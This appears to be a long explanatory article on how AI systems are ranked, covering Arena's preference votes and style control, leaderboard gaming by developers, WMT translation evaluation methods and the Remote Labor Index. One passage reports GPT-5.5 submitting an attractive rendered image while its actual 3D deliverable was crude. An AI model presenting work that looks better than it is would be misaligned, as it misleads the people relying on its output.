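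Live contests avoid some of these problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes Ultra-CC, an AI system that took part in the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same time limits as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required about 361. These are absolute scores on the same problems, so readers can compare the system with people without converting to Elo.

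An OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, another programming contest, and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Under Codeforces' formula, no finite rating makes first place the expected result. CodeElo's formula does give a number, but it is only the rating at which one person would be expected to finish ahead. That rating depends on who else entered, not on how far ahead the winner was.

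## Arena: votes for preferred answers against scores for correct ones

Codeforces uses hidden tests to check whether a program is correct, but Arena, a website that opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and later went by LMArena, has no answer key. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both. The scores use the Elo scale, but they measure which answers people prefer, so correctness counts only as far as voters notice and care about it.

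### From votes to scores

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names stay hidden until the user votes, and votes cast after seeing the names don't count. Arena picks the two models for each comparison, or "battle", at random. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives public models roughly equal chances of being picked, with extra turns for new and leading ones. Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

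Arena discards some votes before it computes scores, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most repeated 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has removed the votes of people whose choices look arbitrary.

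Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. The fit gives less weight to pairings that appear often, so heavily sampled models don't dominate the result. It also corrects for two biases that Arena found after it began turning some ordinary chats into battles in March 2026. In those battles, users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

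Arena uses the confidence intervals around its scores to compute each model's rank spread, the best and worst rank it could plausibly have. On a text board from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5 has a score of 1504 ± 4, or 1500 to 1508. Two models have intervals entirely above 1508, so its best rank is third. Nine models, including those two, have intervals that reach above 1500, so its worst rank is tenth.

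These were the top scores on the text board of 22 November 2026, which Arena (2026) based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models:

| Rank | Model and reasoning setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 |
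| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 |

The leader's 25-point advantage over the eighth model gives it an expected score of only 53.6%. With gaps this small, a few votes can change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the method searches for the votes with the most influence on the ranking. Removing the same number at random would rarely change the top model.

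Arena also publishes a version of the leaderboard that leaves out ties. In that version, the leader scores 1550 instead of 1526 and Fable 5 scores 1523 instead of 1504, so the gap between them grows from 22 points to 27.

Arena also has separate boards for particular kinds of prompt. In November 2025 it added boards for eight occupational fields and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts and separate the models more sharply. These boards have fewer votes, so their scores are less certain. On one category board, the leader had 605 votes and an interval of ± 25, compared with ± 10 on the overall board.

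### Style control

Voters may reward an answer's length and layout as well as its content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction in 2024 that Arena calls style control. They added the differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry fit. With one style feature, the formula is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z).

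Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of style. The fit estimates γ and the strengths together. For length, z is the difference in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) divided by the total for both answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

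Suppose model A writes answers twice as long as B's and wins 60% of their battles, a lead of 70 points. If the fit shows that being twice as long is worth 40 points, A's style-controlled lead is 30. The fit can estimate the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when its answer is unusually long, the fit can attribute the extra wins to length.

When Arena applied style control to its 2024 board, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect of the style features. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, but in August 2025 it stopped using style control on its search board because style affected votes differently there.

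The correction can also remove credit for real quality. Li and colleagues point out that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which makes it a better answer. Long answers win more often, but the voting data don't show how often the length itself was the reason.

### What a vote rewards

The most detailed measurement comes from Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They analysed 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, and they estimated how much accuracy, style and the model itself contributed to each voter's choice. The table shows how often a voter with average tastes would prefer one answer to another that is the same in every other measured respect. The Elo column gives the paper's estimates converted to Elo points.

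| Advantage of one answer over the other | Share of votes | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% | 175 |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% | 68 |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% | 50 |
| Contains a table | 54% | 28 |

Accuracy had the largest effect overall, mostly because voters penalize bad answers. A serious error hurts an answer far more than a modest difference in length helps it. But being one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times as long judging from the published spread, helps an answer more than having a perfect accuracy score instead of a 7.

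Length can also influence a leaderboard more than these figures suggest. About 40% of the answers had a perfect accuracy score, and differences between models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, most of which was between answers from the same model. If two good models usually both answer correctly, accuracy separates them in only a few battles, but consistently writing longer answers can help one of them in nearly every battle.

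Voters also differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy, but their model didn't allow negative weights. A version that did fitted the data equally well, with an estimated 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. Some of the 16% may want accurate answers but be unable to recognize them, which would produce the same votes. The researchers also simulated users who each had to choose one of ten models for all their prompts. For 53% of users, the best choice differed from the model that was best on average. An Arena score reflects the average voter's preferences, which may differ from the reader's.

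*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found similar effects in about 127,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After allowing for the models' identities and the other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for vocabulary variety. Bold text mattered much less when users had exchanged several messages with the models, but those users chose to continue and may have differed in other ways.

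Fully controlling for these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. On the live Compar:IA board, turning on the control for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. A reader could reasonably see either ranking as the true one, depending on whether they consider clear formatting part of a good answer.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly Chatbot Arena voters encouraged different traits, and found strengths of 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness. It examined each trait separately, so a long, well-organized answer that was also correct counted towards all three. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the effects together, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the result that accuracy matters most.

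### Arena scores and benchmark accuracy

Arena rankings partly agree with accuracy rankings, as we would expect if voters reward both correctness and style. The table gives correlations between votes and benchmarks, with and without controls for style.

| Votes from | Benchmark | Models | Without control | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA | GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
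| Compar:IA | Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Compar:IA | LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Compar:IA | Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| RSI Arena | Progress on a set of benchmarks | 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | – |

The last row comes from *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected votes on ten models trained by AI agents. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports a Spearman's rho of up to 0.70 between Chatbot Arena and a benchmark built from recent research papers.

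Correlations of about 0.7 are much lower than most of those Remeli and Hardt found with an LLM judge. Their judge looked for the correct answer, whereas Arena users can ask for a poem or advice and may care more about tone than facts. In *RSI Arena*, human votes agreed best with the benchmarks WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), on which LLM judges rate answers to chat prompts. The type of task and the way of judging it seem to explain much of the disagreement.

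Controlling for style doesn't bring the Compar:IA rankings closer to benchmark accuracy. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, the correlation between rankings and accuracy was slightly lower on all seven benchmarks they tested, though every difference could be due to chance. This could happen if better models also format their answers better, because controlling for formatting would then remove some of the evidence about ability.

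Style still accounts for a large part of the gaps between models' Arena scores. *RSI Arena* reports that the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and that controlling for style cut the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 points to 208. The correlation with benchmarks hardly changed because the order of the models stayed much the same. Controlling for style may therefore matter little for deciding which model is better, but it greatly changes the win rate calculated from the gap.

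### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Two models can also be nearly tied on one kind of score and far apart on the other. In September 2026, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505. That one-point lead gives Fable 5 an expected score of 50.1% against Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates on paid freelance projects of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6. A project counted as a success if human evaluators judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's.

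Chance is unlikely to explain either result. On the autumn board, Fable 5 had about 45,000 votes and Opus 4.6 about 84,000, with intervals of ± 4 and ± 3 points. If the errors are independent, Fable 5's true lead is between −4 and +6 points. The freelance test, the Remote Labor Index, has 240 projects, so the rates correspond to 38 and 10 successes. The difference between the rates is nearly 12 percentage points, with a standard error of less than 3.

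Part of the contrast comes from the units. If each project were a match, with a tie whenever both models succeeded or both failed, Fable 5 would have an expected score of 55.8% and a lead of about 41 Elo points. If ties were left out and the models' successes were unrelated, the lead would be about 250 points. Both leads are much larger than one point.

The most obvious difference is the tasks. Arena describes its text board as a test of everyday chat, while the freelance projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation and audio. Two models can give equally good advice about a cover letter even if only one can produce a usable floor plan. When a chat prompt is easy for both models, voters have little besides style to judge by. About 24% of the votes involving each of these two models were ties.

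The judging also differed. Arena voters write their own prompts and may know exactly what they want, but they can vote after a quick look. Evaluators of the freelance work compared it with a professional's version and could open the files. This matters because a deliverable can look better than it is. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. Someone who saw only the picture could easily have preferred that submission.

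The agent software and settings also differed, both between Arena and the freelance test and between the two models' freelance runs. Opus 4.6 got its 4.17% in Claude Cowork. Fable 5 worked in Claude Code, with a tool for operating a computer, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $150. A second agent criticized its work and sent it back for revision. On Arena, the median cost of a task was $0.14 for Fable 5 and $0.07 for Opus 4.6. A person voting on chat answers can't see how well either model would use a large budget.

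The gap between 15.8% and 4.17% is therefore between two systems, each made up of a model, software and a budget. Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison for Fable 5 because the Center for AI Safety tested it in the new setup, though with a $50 budget. It succeeded on 8.3% of projects, about half Fable 5's rate. No published result shows how Opus 4.6 would do in that setup, so how much of its deficit comes from the model is unknown.

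Both scores help in choosing between the two models. For ordinary chat, the votes suggest that an average user would have no preference, so the cheaper Opus 4.6 is a sensible choice. For freelance projects, Fable 5 is the better choice, although it would still fail on about five in six. Agent Arena, the board Arena opened in June 2026 to rank agents, relies on signals such as whether users download the files and how often they have to correct the model, not on chat votes.

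### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

A developer who knows what voters like can build a model to win votes. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimized for conversation, not from the model people could download.

Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. Many of the model's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place when Arena tested it. By 22 November 2026 it was 260th of 427, mostly because many stronger models had joined.

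Voters presumably did prefer the experimental model's answers, so the episode doesn't show that their votes were wrong. The score misled readers because they thought it described a model they could use, and perhaps ability in general. Accuracy on a fixed test can also come from a version readers can't use, but adding emoji to the answers wouldn't raise it.

Arena now requires a developer who wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the model Arena tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

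### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of about two million battles. They found that a few large companies could test many private variants of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In its experiments, training on Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on prompts like Arena's.

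Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants raises the reported score even if the variants are identical, because each measured score is partly luck and the highest one probably had a lot of good luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal apparently from Arena's team, objects that they drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes. In the rebuttal's own simulation, 50 identical variants ended up with almost the same scores, and the gain was roughly a tenth as large.

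A rough calculation shows why the two sides got such different answers. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. On the autumn 2026 board, a model with about 800 votes had an interval of ± 21, or a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 20 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck, or about 10 points with 4,000 votes each. A gain of 100 points needs a standard deviation of about 54, which is plausible only if the variants differ in how much voters like them.

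If the variants differ, most of the gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen variant. Fresh votes after release would remove the part of the gain due to luck but not the part due to tuning. But tuning to voters' tastes could make the score a worse guide to accuracy if the developer chooses a variant for its tone and length.

Arena replied that its rules had covered testing before release since March 2024, and said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Singh and colleagues had also found that Arena had silently withdrawn far more models than it listed as retired. Arena promised to be clearer about which models it had retired, and now keeps a public list of them. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models that developers had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they had enough new votes after release.

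Arena did not adopt the paper's main proposals, which were to limit the number of private variants and to stop developers from withholding scores. Its April 2026 policy still allows multiple variants and shares the results of anonymous tests only with the developer. It also gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. A reader can now tell that a score is new, but not how many variants the developer tried before choosing that one.

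### Repeated prompts

Arena's scores also depend on which prompts people send. Suppose model A wins 80% of its battles with B on programming prompts and 30% on writing prompts. If users send 50 of each, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If users then send 100 more programming prompts, A wins 67.5% of all 200 battles and leads by 127 points, though neither model has changed.

Arena's filter limits exact repeats of a prompt, but it would presumably miss the same question in different words, and it doesn't limit the share of prompts on one subject. Someone who wanted to raise a model's score could send many varied prompts of the kind the model does well on, as long as their voting didn't look suspicious.

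Whether repetition is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. If two thirds of the people who use chatbots want help with programming, a leaderboard of their preferences should give programming two thirds of the weight. If the extra prompts come from a few enthusiasts or from a developer, they shouldn't increase programming's weight. The votes alone don't show which case applies. Category boards help because each covers one subject, so readers can weight the subjects to suit their needs.

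### Near-identical models and cycles

Copies of a model can also change the scores if the results are not transitive, that is, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C but C usually beats A. Votes can produce such cycles even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes.

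If each pair meets equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same rating. If the developer of C then enters a second copy of it, which wins half its battles against the original, B gains another opponent it usually beats and A gains another it usually loses to. B ends up about 29 points above the two copies of C, and A about 29 points below them. The fit then predicts that B will beat A in 58% of battles, but A actually wins 67%. With ten copies of C, B would be about 180 points above A.

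Arena's reweighting doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for how often pairings appear, not for how similar the models are. The top 15 models in November 2026 included close relatives, such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at two reasoning settings each. These near-copies cause a problem only if a single score per model fits the results badly, and readers can't check that without the win rates for each pair of models.

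In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different kind of rating, based on a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The prompt player does well when the prompt separates the two models, while the king and the rebel do well when their models win. The researchers compute an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, and rate each model by how well it does when the other players use their equilibrium strategies.

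Adding copies of a prompt or a model makes no difference in this system. If someone adds a hundred copies of a prompt, they share the weight the original had, because they give the prompt player no new way to separate the models. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and a standard way of choosing among them favours spreading the weight over as many options as possible, which would reward copying. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a rule that treats near-identical options as one.

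The equilibrium ratings are harder to interpret. A lead no longer translates into a probability of winning a vote, and the prompt weights come from the game instead of from what people ask. A rare kind of prompt that separates the models well could count for more than a common one on which they all do equally well. The ratings are therefore more useful to a developer looking for a model's weaknesses than to someone who wants to know which model most users would prefer.

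## Machine translation: from ranking systems to grading them

Arena's voters choose between answers but don't grade them. Machine translation researchers used to work in much the same way before switching to grades. The field's main contest is the yearly general translation task at the Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT because it began as a workshop. Teams translate the same unseen texts, and people judge the results. WMT's overview (2016) shows that judges graded adequacy and fluency in 2006 and 2007, ranked competing translations from 2007 to 2016, and tried out a grade from 0 to 100 in 2016. WMT made that grade its official method in 2017. Since 2024, most judges have marked the errors in a translation before grading it.

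### Ranking five translations

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes the last contest decided by ranking, which had 102 submissions in 12 translation directions. An annotator saw a source sentence, a professional translation for reference, and the outputs of up to five unnamed systems in random order. They ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed.

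Ranking five outputs gives ten pairwise comparisons. If several systems had produced identical translations, the annotator saw the translation once and the organizers credited its ranking to all of them, so 32,499 rankings gave 569,287 comparisons instead of 324,990. The organizers kept only which system won each comparison, not by how much.

They turned the comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games. TrueSkill describes each competitor's strength by a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. Leaving out ties, the chance that A beats B is

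Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability, and β is how much a competitor's performance varies from one comparison to the next. After each comparison, the winner's mean rises, the loser's falls, and both standard deviations shrink. The change in a competitor's mean is proportional to its σ², so ratings move a lot at first and less as evidence builds up, whereas the K-factor in ordinary Elo is fixed.

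To find out which differences were reliable, the organizers ran TrueSkill on 1,000 random resamples of the comparisons. They recorded each system's rank in every run, then dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% to get a range of plausible ranks. WMT grouped systems with overlapping ranges into one cluster and treated them as tied.

Clusters can hide differences that appear in the data. In German–English, the University of Edinburgh's neural system was alone in first place, and the next six systems shared a cluster. Within that cluster, Online-B had a rank range of 2 to 5 and a Johns Hopkins system had a range of 6 to 7. These two ranges don't overlap, but the overlapping ranges of other systems connect them, so the two systems officially tied.

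### Grading one translation

Bojar and colleagues also tested direct assessment, in which a person grades one translation at a time. A crowd worker saw the reference translation and one system's output, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well the output expressed the reference's meaning. In a separate fluency test, workers saw only the output.

Some of the outputs were deliberately damaged copies of others, with a random phrase replacing some of the words. The organizers discarded the grades of workers who didn't reliably grade these copies lower than the originals. Only 735 of the 1,307 workers who graded adequacy passed this check, leaving 168,000 of 341,520 grades.

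Some people grade generously and others harshly, so the organizers standardized the grades for each worker:

z = (grade − worker's mean grade) / standard deviation of the worker's grades.

A grade of 90 from a generous worker with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 has a z-score of +1, as does a grade of 70 from a harsh worker with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A system's score is the average z-score of its translations.

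The table compares the two methods on the same systems. The leader is the top system in the official ranking, and its grade is the average before standardization.

| Direction | Correlation between TrueSkill scores and standardized grades | Leader's TrueSkill score | Leader's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.997 | 0.62 | 75.4 |
| Finnish–English | 0.996 | 0.42 | 66.3 |
| Turkish–English | 0.988 | 0.82 | 57.1 |
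| English–Russian | 0.975 | 0.79 | 69.0 |
| German–English | 0.964 | 0.82 | 75.8 |
| Russian–English | 0.961 | 0.45 | 73.3 |
| Romanian–English | 0.920 | 0.58 | 73.9 |

The agreement is impressive because researchers made the rankings and crowd workers gave the grades. Some of the agreement comes from very weak systems that any method would put last. In Russian–English, leaving out the weakest of the ten systems lowers the correlation to about 0.8. A rule-based system from the company PROMT came ninth in that ranking but fifth by grades.

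The top Turkish–English and German–English systems have the same TrueSkill score, but their average grades are almost 19 points apart. Different workers and reference translations may explain part of the gap, but the rankings couldn't have shown it.

Standardization removes much of this information again. The Turkish–English leader has a higher z (0.163) than the Romanian–English leader (0.129), although its average grade is about 17 points lower. If a worker grades only translations from Turkish, subtracting the worker's mean sets their average to zero, however bad the translations are. Adding weak systems to the pool would also raise the standardized scores of the others, so the standardized score is partly a relative rating.

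### Why WMT changed to grades

Bojar and colleagues noted that rankings can't show absolute quality. They also cited a known bias in ranking several outputs together, which favors systems that often appear beside weak ones. Agreement between annotators was also low. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, two annotators scored 0.357 on average, and annotators who repeated a comparison scored 0.529 for agreement with themselves.

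The rankings also took 150 annotators 939 hours, and WMT relied on the competing teams to supply the annotators. Grading against a reference requires only one language, so crowd workers could do it, and they could also grade sentences longer than the ranking task's 30-word limit. WMT's presentation of the trial, *Direct Assessment* (2016), reports that there were enough workers to grade every direction into English, but only English to Russian in the other direction. The grades detected almost as many significant differences between systems as the rankings did, without the extra comparisons that the rankings gained from identical outputs. Bojar and colleagues counted the crowd's grades but not its hours, so it is hard to compare the effort the two methods took.

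### The 2018 dispute over human parity

Researchers can use grades to test whether a machine translates as well as a person. In *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system did. Bilingual crowd workers graded single sentences against the Chinese source. The best system's grades didn't differ significantly from those of a new professional translation, which was the paper's definition of parity. Noisy grading makes this kind of parity easier to reach because it hides real differences.

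In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk disputed the result. They had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the professional translation, either sentence by sentence or as whole documents. For adequacy, the translators saw the Chinese text and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. For fluency, they saw only the two English versions. Each row of the table covers about 200 judgements, and the last column converts them to Elo points, counting a tie as half a win.

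| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Human's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% | −28 |
| Adequacy | Document | 37% | 11% | 52% | +53 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% | +68 |
| Fluency | Document | 22% | 29% | 50% | +98 |

The preference for the human text was significant in every row except sentence-level adequacy, where the machine's small lead could be due to chance.

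The sentence and document rows differ only in the amount of text, so comparing them shows the effect of context. Excluding ties, the human translation won 46% of the adequacy judgements for sentences and 58% for documents. If the judgements are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 80 trials. Evaluators can spot errors in a document that they can't see in a single sentence, such as a name translated in two different ways. The human translation's share of fluency wins also rose, from 62% to 69%, but this could be due to chance.

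Hassan and colleagues also asked about adequacy in single sentences, but they had crowd workers grade the translations. Switching to pairwise choices by professionals did not reveal a human advantage on that question. The test was small, though, and the human version's true share of decisive judgements could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 53%. Context can't explain the fluency result at sentence level, but the pairwise format, the professional judges or the new question could.

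*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined rater skill separately by having professional translators and non-experts make the same kind of pairwise ranking. The professionals agreed more with one another and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. The test set also affected the result. Part of the Chinese text had been translated from English, and when the researchers kept only text originally written in Chinese, the evidence went against parity between human and machine translation.

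Neither study isolated the effect of relative judgement. To do that, the same people would have to judge the same texts with the same context, both one at a time and side by side. The case against parity in 2018 therefore rests more on context, the origin of the source text and rater skill than on any general advantage of comparisons over grades.

In 2020, members of the Läubli and Toral teams jointly recommended that parity tests use professional translators, whole documents, separate fluency judgements and original source texts. By then WMT had begun to show some annotators the sentences of a document in order. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals mark errors in output from WMT's 2020 contest with the full documents in view. The professionals clearly preferred human translations, and their ranking of the systems differed substantially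 from that of WMT's crowd workers.

Context may still matter only in a few places, as the title of Ahrii Kim's study *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, 2025) suggests. This is compatible with the 2018 result, since a few sentences can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal translations.

### Marking errors, then grading

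Freitag and colleagues used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark each error and record its type and severity. The score is calculated from these errors, and a major one usually counts five times as much as a minor one. Error span annotation (ESA), which WMT adopted in 2024, drops the error types and adds an overall grade.

An ESA annotator reads the source and one translation, highlights each error and labels it minor or major. Major errors change the meaning significantly or make the text hard to understand. The annotator then sets a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means substantial problems, 66 means small ones and 100 means a perfect translation. The highlighted errors give the grade a visible basis. A system's score is an average of its grades, so it doesn't require a rating model.

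Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that 60 systems, including LLMs, took part in the 2025 contest. Professional annotators judged the systems, and Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

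Even people find it difficult to decide exactly where an error is. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites F1 scores, calculated on the characters marked as errors, from that year's test of automatic evaluators. The best automatic systems, all based on LLMs, scored 9–13%, while human annotators scored 47%.

### Grading side by side in 2026

The 2026 contest brought back comparison while keeping grades. WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive human evaluation", and Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), several of them contest organizers, describe the method in *Contrastive ESA*. The annotator sees several translations of a document side by side, marks the errors in each and grades each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Under the guidelines, a translation graded 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, one graded 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, and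 one graded 20 or below needs a complete retranslation.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the method with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese passages from the 2025 contest, translated by nine systems and a person. Every annotator saw the document context, and only the number of translations on screen changed. These are some of the average grades:

| Translator | One on screen | Two | Three | Four |
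|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Professional translator | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Average of all ten | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

This comes much closer than the 2018 studies to isolating the effect of comparison. The professional translator placed fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. The gap to Gemini shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9 when they saw three at a time. Comparison may have helped annotators notice what is good about a human translation, but with 97 passages, a three-point shift could also be chance.

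The effect on the grades themselves is clearer. The same ten translations averaged 72.9 when graded alone and 79.7 when graded in pairs, so grades from contests that display translations differently aren't directly comparable, even if both use a 0–100 scale. The order of the systems changed much less.

Showing three translations together cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, because annotators had to read the source only once. The typical difference between two annotators' grades for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points. The old bias from neighbouring outputs remained but was small. A translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the screen.

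WMT also planned to grade every system except obviously broken ones, but to spend more effort on some than on others. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. After a first round that covers every system, the method chooses the next system to grade with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With ten systems, the leader gets about 34% of the further grades and the last system about 3%, so most of the extra effort goes to the close contests at the top.

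Plain averages are unfair when systems are graded on different texts, since some systems may get harder ones. Suppose system A gets 90 on an easy text and 60 on a hard one, while B gets 85 on the easy text and has no grade on the hard one. B's average is 85 and A's is 75, although A did better on the text they share. The proposed correction treats each grade as the system's quality plus the text's difficulty. It predicts a 55 for B on the hard text, which lowers B's average to 70. The corrected grade depends on how other systems did, as a relative rating does.

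### What the 2026 grades depend on

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest's grades in *In the Blind*. Their own entry chose a translation for each document from a set of machine outputs, mostly by an automatic quality score. It averages 75.8 and ranks 13th of 44 if every passage counts equally, but 67.4 and 20th if every document does. The entry was weakest on spoken texts, which make up a fifth of the passages but two thirds of the documents, because each spoken document was a single passage while a software document could have up to 37. The choice between averaging over passages and over documents resembles the one between micro and macro F1, and it is unclear from the released data which average the official score uses.

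Human translations written from scratch had the highest average score, both by passage and by document. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, ranked eighth by passage and second by document. These rankings are only a rough guide, because annotators graded the systems on different subsets and human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis. But they suggest that careful human translation still had an advantage over the LLM-based systems in 2026, and that "human level" depends on how the person worked.

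Kanojia and colleagues also compared their entry with six of the strongest systems on the same passages. From English into Japanese, it averaged 79.0 and trailed those systems by 9.5 points. From Chinese into Japanese, its average was lower, at 72.9, but it trailed by only 2.7 points, presumably because the Chinese texts were harder for every system. A customer deciding how much proofreading to pay for would use the average scores, while a developer looking for the language pair with the most room to catch up would use the gaps.

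## Remote Labor Index: a success rate and an Elo score anchored to people

Translation contests grade machines and professionals on the same scale, while the Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses the professional's work as the standard. The RLI is the freelance test on which Claude Fable 5 far outscored Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety and the data-labelling company Scale AI released it in October 2025 to measure how well AI agents do paid work. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports both a success rate and an Elo score for each agent, based on its work on the benchmark's 240 freelance projects.

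Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the finished deliverable. The work falls into 23 categories, including architecture, game development, and video and audio production. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and reported a median cost of $200.

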